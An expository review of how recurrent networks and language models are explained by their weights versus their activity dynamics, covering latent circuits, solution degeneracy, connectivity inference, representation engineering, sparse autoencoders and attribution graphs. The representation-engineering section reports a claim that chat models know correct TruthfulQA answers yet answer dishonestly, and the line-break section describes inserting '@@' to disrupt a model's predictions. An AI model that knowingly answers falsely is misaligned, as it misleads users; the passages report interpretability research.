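The variables in a low-rank network do not have labelled roles. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, instead look for a small circuit whose nodes have known roles. They trained a 50-unit network on Mante and colleagues' task of judging motion or colour, then fitted an eight-node circuit to its activity and output. The circuit has two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice.

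The fit yields two things. One is a small matrix, w, of connections between the nodes. The other is a table, Q, that gives each node a pattern of activity across the 50 units. If the circuit captures the dynamics exactly, the two weight matrices satisfy

w = Qᵀ W Q

where W is the large network's weight matrix. The derivation also assumes that both networks use the same squashing function and that their activity covers enough different states. Langdon and Engel note that the equation is likely to hold only approximately in practice.

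The procedure that fits the circuit never uses W, so comparing the two sides of the equation is a real test. In the example network, the two sides had a correlation of 0.89. The nodes for motion and colour excite the corresponding choices. Each context node inhibits the stimulus nodes irrelevant in that context, so the motion cue suppresses colour and vice versa.

Langdon and Engel then used the small circuit to predict the effect of changing the large network's weights. Changing the connection from node j to node i by an amount δ corresponds to the change

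W → W + δ qᵢ qⱼᵀ

where qᵢ and qⱼ are the patterns of the two nodes. One connection in the circuit therefore corresponds to a pattern of small changes spread over many weights.

They weakened the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes. As the circuit predicted, colour began to influence the large network's decisions even when the network should have judged only motion. Red calls for a right choice in this task. When they weakened the connection from the red node to that choice, the network chose right less often in the colour context, again as predicted.

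These tests support the idea that a single explanation can be of both kinds. The circuit is a readable wiring diagram that generates the trajectories and predicts the effects of changing the real weights. But Langdon and Engel decided in advance that there would be eight nodes, and gave each its role by linking it to an input or output. They used the fit only to find how the nodes are connected. When they shuffled the activity between kinds of trial and fitted circuits to the result, the connections varied more than before, so the activity constrains the circuit beyond what the task requires.

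### Does the network block irrelevant evidence?

The inhibitory circuit seems to contradict Mante and colleagues' finding that both kinds of evidence enter the hidden layer in both contexts. Langdon and Engel argue that whether irrelevant evidence appears suppressed depends on which directions in state space are examined. They trained a linear decoder to read motion evidence from their network's activity, and it found as much when the network was judging colour as when it was judging motion. But along the direction that the circuit assigns to motion, motion evidence was suppressed when it was irrelevant.

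They pushed the activity along each direction to find out which one matters for behaviour. A push along the circuit's direction changed the network's choices, while an equally large push along the decoder's direction had little effect. The activity contained the irrelevant evidence, but in a form that hardly influenced the output.

Langdon and Engel also found Mante and colleagues' selection vector in their own networks. They regard it as a local, linear description of what the inhibitory circuit does. If so, the evidence gets in and the circuit suppresses it, and a person needs the connections to see how both can be true. Units in Langdon and Engel's networks, unlike tanh units, cannot have negative activations, so their result does not prove that Mante and colleagues' network used inhibition the same way.

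### When a few dimensions are not enough

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic proposed, as a working hypothesis, that low-dimensional structure in the weights determines the dynamics and computations of recurrent networks in general. Recent experiments show where this hypothesis can fail.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to control an agent that moves along a track and must stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials nothing marks the zone, so the network has to work out the agent's position by adding up its speed. In the network they examined most closely, the two largest parts of the weight matrix carry the position. The five largest are enough to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but earning more than 99% takes at least 224. At unfamiliar speeds, accurate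 stopping takes more than 128 parts.

The smaller parts correct errors. When Hawes and Nolan changed the agent's speed for a single step, the network's estimate of its position went wrong but recovered on the next step. With only the two largest parts in place, the estimate did not recover. Removing the influence of the smaller parts on the two largest ones quickly reduced the rewards on unmarked trials to zero.

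The figure of 224 may overstate how much of the matrix the network needs, because Hawes and Nolan ranked the parts by size. Operative dimensions might give a smaller number. But the corrections are especially important at speeds the network did not encounter in training, so a search limited to familiar states might miss some of them. An account without those corrections can explain how the network tracks position but still fail to explain why it does so accurately.

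Low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for simple activity. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, point out that removing connections at random makes a low-rank matrix formally full-rank. Removing a random half of the million weights in the first example and doubling the rest leaves each unit with roughly the same total input, so the equation for k still nearly holds, although the matrix no longer has rank one. Conversely, Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, show that activity in a low-rank network can become high-dimensional if random inputs push it in many directions.

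There is also no general rule for which weights one can ignore. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, removed selected parts of the weight matrices of trained networks. The parts a network could lose without harm differed between tasks and between networks trained on the same task.

These methods are harder to extend to tasks that need many variables than to networks with many units. Low-rank theory becomes more accurate as networks grow. In the network that responds only to stimulus A, a hundred times as many units would cut the output error to about a tenth. But when Valente and colleagues trained networks to recall older and older items in a sequence, the rank their method required rose along with the number of items. Krause and colleagues needed more operative dimensions for networks that produced several sine waves at once, and they leave open whether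 their approach will extend to harder problems in AI. A derivation that ended with 200 variables that all affect one another could be correct without helping anyone understand the network.

### Weights that matter only for learning

Even a perfect derivation of the dynamics leaves out some information about the weights. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) studied rank-one linear networks, whose behaviour is fully determined by four overlaps between the input, recurrent and output weight vectors. Six other quantities, including the lengths of these vectors, don't affect the network's behaviour but do influence how it learns.

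Two weights in a row show how this is possible. A signal that passes through weights of 1 and 1 comes out the same as one that passes through weights of 2 and 0.5, because the product is 1 in both cases. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a small training step changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second, so the second pair's product changes about twice as fast.

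Ger and Barak built two networks that differed only in such invisible quantities. Their hidden activity and outputs were identical, and adding noise to the input revealed no difference. When training on a new task began, one network's progress stalled for a while and the other's did not. Ten equations, covering the four visible quantities and the six invisible ones, predicted how both networks learned. The invisible quantities are therefore needed to explain how these networks will respond to further training, though not to explain what they do now.

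## Whether networks with different weights compute in the same way

Ger and Barak's two networks had different weights but identical activity. If this is common among networks that learn the same task, it favours explaining them by their dynamics. A single account of the dynamics would cover them all, whereas each network would need its own account based on weights. This argument is much weaker if the dynamics also vary between equally good networks.

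Some differences between weights are only differences in labelling. If we reverse the sign of unit B in the two-unit network, along with its input and output weights, both hidden weights change from −1.5 to +1.5. The units now excite each other, and the attractors lie at (1.29, 1.29) and (−1.29, −1.29). The map of state space is a mirror image of the old one, and the network stores its bit exactly as before, although its wiring diagram would look like a different mechanism. Renumbering the units makes no difference either, and 128 units can be numbered in more than 10²¹⁵ ways. The important question is whether networks differ in ways that no relabelling can remove. Researchers call it solution degeneracy when networks trained on one task perform equally well with different weights, different dynamics or both.

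### The same fixed points in different architectures

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: storing three bits, producing a sine wave at a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. The networks had one of four recurrent architectures, three of them with gates, and used either tanh or ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They also varied in size, from 64 to 256 units, and in how strongly training penalised large weights. The researchers trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points.

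One study compared the geometry of networks' activity using a method called SVCCA. For each pair of networks, SVCCA takes both networks' responses to the same inputs and keeps the directions that contain most of the variation. It then finds weighted sums of activations in one network that correlate as closely as possible with weighted sums in the other. By this measure, networks with the same architecture or the same activation function resembled one another and differed systematically from networks in other groups.

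They also compared the networks' fixed points. For the three-bit task, they released each network's activity 100 times near each fixed point and tabulated the probabilities of where it ended up. For the two-unit network, the table would show that activity released near the saddle reaches each attractor about half the time, and that activity released near an attractor returns to it. Any network with one saddle between two attractors gives much the same table, wherever the three points lie in state space.

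These tables were very similar across architectures. As in Sussillo and Barak's networks, eight attractors stored the three bits, and each sine wave had one fixed point at its centre. In the integration task, all the architectures had approximate line attractors, but plain networks kept the total along a single direction, while gated networks spread it over many slowly decaying directions.

One comparison makes SVCCA hard to trust as a test of whether two networks perform a task in the same way. On the integration task, SVCCA similarity was higher, on average, between trained and untrained ReLU networks than between trained ReLU and trained tanh networks. The measure was evidently more sensitive to the activation function than to whether a network could do the task.

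The comparison of fixed points works only for networks with the same number of them, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks that differed from the most common number, which were less than 10% of the total. This weakens the comparison, because those networks are the most likely to have learned a different solution. The result is still good evidence for the dynamical view, because the same map describes gated and plain networks even though their equations are very different.

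### Equal performance with different dynamics

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They began with two tanh units that follow the same equation as the two-unit network, but with all four weights trainable. The activity starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. The task doesn't constrain the activity between those two times or afterwards.

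Training 10,000 such networks produced several kinds of solution. In some, the activity settles at an attractor near the target. In others, it circles on a closed loop that passes close to the target. In a third kind, it passes through the target and then decays to zero. Relabelling the units cannot turn one kind into another, because their attractors differ. Some solutions form a continuous band in the space of possible weights, while others lie in separate regions. The random starting weights largely determine where training ends.

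Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three harder tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart and has to produce an output pulse the same interval after the second. One network times both intervals along a single trajectory. The first pulse starts a countdown from the longest interval, and the second moves the activity back to an earlier point on the same trajectory. Another network uses a different region of state space for each interval.

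Both networks perform well on the intervals they were trained on, but they make different mistakes on other intervals. If the second pulse is late enough, the first network produces its output before the pulse arrives, because the countdown has run out. The second network's activity keeps circling until the pulse arrives. If another such pulse follows its output, it produces a second output. Someone who had analysed only one of these networks would therefore make wrong predictions about the other.

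The variety is limited, however. Turner and colleagues reduced the dynamics of each network to a small graph of states and the moves between them, and four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks on the timing task. Four types of dynamics are far easier to study than 400 weight matrices. The common types differed between architectures. The most common type among GRUs, a gated architecture, did not appear in any of the 400 plain networks.

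The earlier study found so much agreement partly because of its choice of tasks. When Turner and colleagues tried the integration task, they found only differences of degree. They suggest that the tasks in the earlier study require an informative output at every moment, while their own require one only at the end of a trial. This explanation seems plausible for the three-bit memory, whose outputs are weighted sums of the hidden activations. Eight lasting combinations of outputs therefore require eight separate regions in which the activity can remain, so the task itself determines much of the map.

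These results are also a problem for the view that people should understand training instead of the trained network. Two networks with the same architecture, objective and learning rule can time an interval in different ways, so someone who knows only those three things can't tell which method a given network uses. They would also need to know the random starting weights. Turner and colleagues could trace the effect of the starting weights in a network with four weights, but this would be much harder in a large network.

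Some parts of a solution can be more consistent across training runs than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studied networks that switch between rhythms. The networks' internal structures varied between runs, but in most runs the group of units responsible for one of the rhythms remained relatively independent of the others. The paper recommends repeating an analysis over several runs before treating any feature as part of how networks do the task.

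### What makes solutions more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues studied when solutions vary and at which level. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: storing bits, producing sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They trained all the networks on a given task to about the same error, and measured how much networks trained under the same conditions differed in their weights, dynamics and behaviour.

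They compared weights by renumbering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining distance between the two weight matrices. They compared behaviour by doubling the length of the trial or the delay and measuring how widely the errors varied across networks.

For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis, or DSA. It combines each state with a number of earlier ones and fits a matrix A that predicts the next combined state from the present one. The distance between two networks is

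distance = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. SVCCA, in contrast, ignores the order of events. If one shuffled the time steps in the same way for both networks, their SVCCA similarity would stay the same, although the shuffled activity would no longer follow either network's dynamics.

DSA also detects differences that a map of fixed points leaves out, such as how fast activity approaches an attractor. Suppose a displacement shrinks to 0.5 of its size at each step in one network and to 0.6 in another. Both networks have a single attractor, so their maps are the same, but the DSA distance between them is 0.1. This helps to reconcile the two large studies, which both included the three-bit memory and sine-wave tasks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same fixed-point structure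 in every architecture, while Huang and colleagues found DSA distances between networks that averaged about ten times those between two samples of activity from the same network.

The table shows how four changes affected the differences between networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
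| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for high rank or many connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row is the best evidence for the dynamical view. Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay or requiring a second kind of answer. Each time, the networks' dynamics became more alike while their weights became less alike. This fits a principle proposed by the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, that a harder task leaves fewer ways to succeed. If the pattern holds for much harder tasks, the variety that Turner and colleagues found may partly reflect how simple their tasks were.

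The figures for weights need more caution. The comparison allows for renumbering the units but not for changes of sign, so it would count the inhibitory and excitatory versions of the two-unit network as different. Training also changes the weights more on harder tasks. If this makes the weights larger, the distance between two matrices grows even when the pattern of differences stays the same. For networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights. With this correction, doubling the number of units halves the result even if the typical difference between two matching weights is unchanged. The finding that larger networks have more similar weights may therefore be partly due to the correction. The correction does not affect the results for dynamics and behaviour.

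The result in the second row fits the dynamical view less well. Feature learning is stronger when training reshapes the hidden activity instead of relying on the network's initial random responses. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike during the trained task, but made their behaviour on longer trials more varied. Similar trajectories on familiar inputs therefore did not guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks had fitted their training trials too closely.

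### Three mechanisms for one line attractor

Networks that share a line attractor can also differ in how they prevent irrelevant evidence from moving their activity along it. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of Mante and colleagues' task. The rats heard rapid pulses from the left or right, each high or low in pitch. A cue indicated whether they should judge which side had more pulses or which pitch was more common.

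With s as the selection vector and u as the push from a pulse, a network performs the task if the lasting effect, s · u, is larger when the pulse is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference between the two contexts can be split exactly:

difference = (average s) · (change in u) + (change in s) · (average u)

The change in u has a part along the line attractor and a part at right angles to it, so three mechanisms are possible. The examples below use a line attractor along (1, 1). In each, a relevant pulse eventually moves the activity to (1, 1), and an irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect.

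| What the context changes | s, relevant | s, irrelevant | u, relevant | u, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selection vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The push, along the line | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| The push, at right angles to the line | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Timing distinguishes the mechanisms. If the context changes the push along the line, relevant and irrelevant pulses immediately have different effects on the position along the line. In the other two cases, the difference appears only as the activity returns to the line. The mechanisms also differ in where context has its effect. A change in the selection vector requires a change in the recurrent dynamics of the decision-making region, whereas a change in the push could come from an earlier stage.

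Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 presumed single neurons in seven rats and compared neural activity with behaviour. All the rats performed the task well, but they differed substantially in how they combined the mechanisms. The theory predicts that differences in neural activity accompany particular differences in behaviour, and the data supported this.

Artificial networks trained in the usual way, by gradient descent, varied less than the rats. Pagan and colleagues could build networks that used any combination of the three mechanisms, but training produced only a small part of this range. The agreement among trained networks on this kind of task therefore reflects gradient descent as much as the task.

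*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) supports this conclusion with a method that trains networks one after another and penalizes each new one if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The resulting networks still perform standard neuroscience tasks. They tend to hold the information they need in patterns of activity that keep changing, and they don't use fixed-point attractors or slow regions to hold it. Some do better than ordinary networks in difficult conditions outside the training data.

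So ordinary training tends to produce networks that use fixed points on these tasks, but the tasks can be done without them. A dynamical account of any one network can still be correct, and Pagan and colleagues describe all three mechanisms in terms of state space, so this doesn't show that connections explain a network better than dynamics do. It is less justified to analyse one network and assume that the others work in the same way. This problem is usually worse for accounts based on connections, because weights vary even between networks whose dynamics agree.

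### Inferring connections from activity

If different weights can produce the same activity, the activity alone does not determine the weights. This is rarely a practical problem for artificial networks, but neuroscientists often have to infer connections from recordings, and their difficulties show how much a description of activity leaves unknown about the connections.

Take one unit that excites itself with weight w and receives an input I from outside. For simplicity, leave out the squashing function:

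dx/dt = −x + wx + I

Suppose a recording shows x staying at 1. If w is 0, the input must be 1. If w is 0.9, an input of 0.1 is enough. Someone who doesn't know the input can therefore fit the recording with any weight. But one unit of time after the input stops, the activity has fallen to 37% if w is 0 and only to 90% if w is 0.9.

The same ambiguity arises with real data. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model to recordings from the motor cortex. The error was essentially the same across a wide range of connection strengths, from no recurrent connections to strong ones that depend on neurons' preferred directions of movement.

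Methods that infer a circuit's connections from its activity can fail even when every unit is recorded. Das and Fiete (2019), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, tested sophisticated inference methods on large amounts of data from all the units of a circuit and found systematic errors that more data could not correct. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), the methods typically find connections that don't exist. This happens when units are strongly correlated and the method's assumptions don't quite match the true dynamics, which the lab considers inevitable in practice.

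Inferring connections from recorded activity can produce a false connection, even in a network of three units. Suppose unit X excites Y and Z with a weight of 1, and Y and Z are not connected. Both settle at tanh(x), where x is the activation of X. A method that assumes each unit's effect is proportional to its activation will wrongly identify Y as driving Z, because Z always equals Y but isn't proportional to X. More recordings of the same kind only make the false connection look more certain. Lowering Y while leaving X alone would expose the mistake, because Z would not change.

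Das and Fiete's remedy also disturbs the activity. Researchers suppress the network with a simple input and then record it while it is far from equilibrium (Fiete Lab, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution*, 2020). Das and Fiete suggest that, with enough such recordings, simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to activity at equilibrium (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2020).

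Under ideal conditions, *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* recovered the connections of a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons from their spikes, with fewer than 1% misclassified. The error rate remained low in several less ideal cases. This doesn't contradict Das and Fiete, who warn about strongly coupled circuits and methods with mismatched assumptions.

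When researchers fit a simpler network to the recorded activity of an artificial network, a good fit is weak evidence that the two networks have similar connections. Valente and colleagues showed this in tests on networks whose weights were known.

### Predicting activity from connections alone

Connections and their strengths may not be enough to determine a network's activity, which also depends on the properties of the units. Suppose that the weights in the two-unit network stay at −1.5, but each unit applies tanh(gx) instead of tanh(x), where g is the unit's gain. Near the origin, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as halving both weights, which removes the network's memory.

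Neuroscientists who have a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, are in this situation. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied it with pairs of artificial networks, a teacher and a student. The student has the same connections as the teacher, but training has to find its other parameters. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes theoretical work on this problem, which found that the connections alone often allow several different dynamics, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can settle which is correct. In the two-unit example, recording unit A is enough to distinguish the two gains, because after a strong pulse its activity stays high with one gain and fades to zero with the other.

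In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built networks whose connections follow those in the fruit fly's visual system. According to the summary in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, networks of this kind accurately predict neural responses in dozens of experimental conditions. The predictions do not come from the wiring alone, because the networks have a few free parameters that researchers must set by other means.

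## Whether language models can be explained by their activity

The dynamical explanations so far concern recurrent networks. In a transformer, activity passes through each layer only once for each new token, so explaining a language model by trajectories first requires choosing what to treat as time.

### Layers and tokens as time

One candidate is depth. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If x is the residual stream and Fₗ is what layer l computes, then

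x after layer l = x + Fₗ(x)

A computer runs a recurrent network in nearly the same way, by repeatedly adding a small multiple of F(x) to x. The residual stream therefore traces a path through state space from the first layer to the last.

But a recurrent network applies the same F at every step, whereas each layer of a transformer has its own weights. A fixed point of one layer may therefore not be a fixed point of the next. Suppose layer A halves the distance between x and 1, and layer B halves the distance between x and −1. Layer A leaves x = 1 unchanged, but layer B moves it to 0. The path also ends at the last layer, whether or not the activity has settled.

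Linear approximations carry over better. Layers A and B each halve the gap between any two starting states, so a quarter of the gap remains after both. In a real model, multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows which small changes grow, which fade and which reach the output. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies this idea to feedforward networks with four and six hidden units, using the standard equation of control engineering:

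next state = A (present state) + B (input)

Moon has to set A to zero because these networks carry no state forward. The remaining terms measure how strongly the input moves each hidden unit and how strongly each unit moves the output, but they are valid only near one chosen input. They can show which units matter, but they don't describe change over time.

The other candidate for the state is the text. A model that writes a sentence runs once per token with the same weights, and each new token is added to its next input. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* calls a network dynamical if its internal state evolves by a rule and influences later outputs. It classes ordinary feedforward networks as static but allows that a transformer generating text can be read as recurrent. The state is then the text so far and what the model has stored about it. This state grows with every token, so it can never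 be a fixed point in the strict sense.

Repetition comes close, however. Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest score and its input is only the last 1,000 tokens. There are finitely many texts of that length, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the model repeats the same loop forever. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ such texts, so we can't conclude from this that a text of ordinary length will loop. If the model picks tokens partly at random, it is more like the recurrent networks driven by noise than like the three-bit memory.

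A transformer also has less need for attractors, because it can access earlier words through attention. A recurrent network that classifies reviews has to hold its running total in its activity, because it can't access the earlier words again.

### Representation engineering

The dispute between Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians has nevertheless reappeared in research on language models. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe the study of circuits as Sherringtonian and propose a Hopfieldian alternative, which studies patterns of activity across many units rather than circuits. Like Olah, they compare a network to a computer program, but they draw the opposite lesson. They say that one could in principle understand a program from its assembly code, but that this is not necessarily a useful way to study it.

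Their basic method finds a direction in activation space for a concept such as truthfulness. They put statements into a template that asks how truthful each one is, and record the activity at the last token. They then take the differences between pairs of recordings and calculate the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction, v, is the reading vector. The score of a new statement is

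score = v · x

where x is the activity that the statement produces. Between 5 and 128 statements are usually enough. The statements need no labels, although a few labelled examples help to choose the layer and the sign of v.

Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they took the answer each model rated most probable, three Llama 2 chat models were right 32% of the time on average. When they took the answer that scored highest on the reading vector, the average rose to between 57% and 61%, depending on which statements they had used to find the vector. They conclude that the models often know the right answer and are being dishonest. The scores alone don't establish this, because activity can contain information that has little influence on the output, as Langdon and Engel found in their networks. Zou and colleagues got better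 evidence by changing the activity. Controlling representations of honesty raised the accuracy of a model's own answers on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points.

They also argue that circuits are unlikely to explain these networks fully, because some networks with residual streams work surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers. This is evidence against explanations in which each step depends on one fixed chain of connections, but it is weaker evidence against connectivity explanations in general. The layers are connected through a shared residual stream that each layer adds to, so the contributions of earlier layers can still reach later ones when a layer in between is missing.

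The Hopfieldian label fits only partly, because Hopfieldians explain behaviour by how activity moves, and a reading vector shows only where the activity is, not what brought it there.

### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose a concept before finding a reading vector for it. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without a list of concepts. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that they rely on the assumption that networks store at least some features as overlapping directions in activation space.

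A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on recorded activity, often from a single layer. It turns the activity x into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one candidate feature, and f gives the strength of each feature in the present activity. A common version of training minimises

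loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where λ sets the price of using features. A higher price gives shorter descriptions but less accurate copies.

In the earlier example of three features packed into two units, two features that occur together each read as 0.5 instead of 1. An autoencoder that had found the features' directions would therefore rebuild the activity (0.5, 0.87) as (0.25, 0.43), losing half of it. In a language model, nobody knows in advance what the missing part contains.

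### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, links features found in activity by means of weights. The method replaces the layers of ordinary hidden units with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of those layers instead of copying its own input. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, the researchers also freeze the attention pattern at its values for one prompt, along with the factors that rescale the activity. Every effect of one feature on another is then linear, and each link has a definite strength:

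link = (activation of the source) × (effective weight from source to target)

Suppose a feature with an activation of 2 writes along the direction (1, 0), and a later feature reads along (0.6, 0.8). If both are at the same position in the text, the link between them is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the first feature is at an earlier position and an attention head copies its output with half of the head's attention, the link is 0.6. On another prompt, the head may give that position only a tenth of its attention, and the link falls to 0.12.

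The result is an attribution graph, which uses both activity and connections. Its nodes come from recorded activity, while its links come from weights combined with the attention pattern of one prompt. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, the graph connects features, input tokens and possible outputs, and has error nodes for any activity the features fail to reconstruct. Researchers can then set a feature to a different value and check how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, lists replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

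Freezing the attention pattern prevents the graph from explaining why a head attended where it did, which was a large part of what needed explaining in the best-studied case of a curved representation.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens without labels giving their length. To place a line break, it has to count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so a line break should come first.

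The researchers began with an attribution graph for this prompt. It contained features whose activity depends on the position in the line, one active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. In a larger set of texts, with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, they found ten such features that together cover the whole range. Like the ten curve detectors, these could be ten separate things or parts of a single one.

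Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The full activity varies in more ways, because it also contains everything else the model is tracking. The ten features mark positions along the curve, and a count between two of these positions activates both features. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say that using the features alone makes the explanation more complicated, which they call a "complexity tax".

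The model stores the count along a curve folded into six dimensions, although a linear formula can predict the count from the activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. On a straight line, the counts 1 and 150 would have to be 149 times as far apart as two neighbouring counts, so either the activations would become very large or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct with far fewer dimensions and without very large activations.

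Two interventions show that the model uses this curve. Removing those six dimensions from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took the prompt with 42 characters, subtracted the average activity for that count and added the average for another count. This changed the model's decision about the line break, even when they changed only those six dimensions.

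Attention heads then compare the count with the line width, and the explanation of this step comes from their weights. The activity at each line break contains a similar curve for the width of the line that just ended. The two curves are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. The matrices W_Q and W_K of certain heads rotate the curves so that the similarity is almost 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer produces almost no alignment.

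The model uses several heads that respond at different distances from the end of the line, because a single head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. The sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. After finding one of these heads, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others.

Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If these two quantities are the axes of a graph, the diagonal separates words that fit from words that don't. The example has 8 characters left and a next word of length 10, so it lies on the side of the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues applied a boundary of this kind to real text, it ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't in 91% of comparisons.

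The count comes mainly from five heads in the first layer. Each makes a rough estimate by multiplying a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, then corrects for long or short tokens. Together they predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with a total of 11 heads from the first two layers.

Knowing which heads matter also suggested how to disrupt the model's predictions. Some of these heads attend to the string "@@", which in records of code changes marks a place where counting might sensibly restart. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the prediction of a line break, although it did not make the line longer. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most left the line break as the top prediction, and most of the few that did not also come from code. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction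 more.

As a line of text gets longer, Haiku's activity moves along the curve from token to token, much as the review classifier's activity moves along its line attractor. In the review classifier, a push along the attractor persists because the activity feeds back. Haiku's first layer instead computes the count again at every token, and a change to the count in a later layer at one token can reach the first layer at the next token only by changing the text. The movement along the curve therefore needs no attractor, and the weights of the heads explain it.

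T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features that encode position in a similar way in openly available models. The models differed in how well they placed line breaks, and size alone did not explain the differences.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, follows activity across layers with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, let J be the average effect of a small change in the residual stream on the residual stream at the last layer, for the same token and later ones, over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step,

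word scores = W_U J x

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final activity into scores for tokens. The scores indicate which words the activity x tends to make the model produce, now or later. This is the kind of linear approximation that people use around fixed points, except that it averages over many contexts.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave words such as "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it gave the rest of "crookedly". Here depth does behave like time, because the intermediate result, nine, appears in earlier layers than the answer, seven.

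The same paper measures how much of the activity matters for a model's reports. When prompted to think of a sport and name it, the model output "Soccer". After the researchers swapped the lens directions for soccer and rugby, it output "Rugby". They then split the activity for many concepts into the part that 16 lens directions could rebuild and the remainder. The lens part accounts for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally strong swap of the remainder did so in only 5%. As in Krause and colleagues' recurrent networks, the size of a pattern was a poor guide to its importance.

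In another test, the model was told to count the characters in each line silently. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the lens gave "forty" and nearby numbers. Without the instruction, such numbers rarely appeared. If Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines the way Haiku does, it normally uses a character count that it is not ready to put into words.

### Structure that belongs to the data

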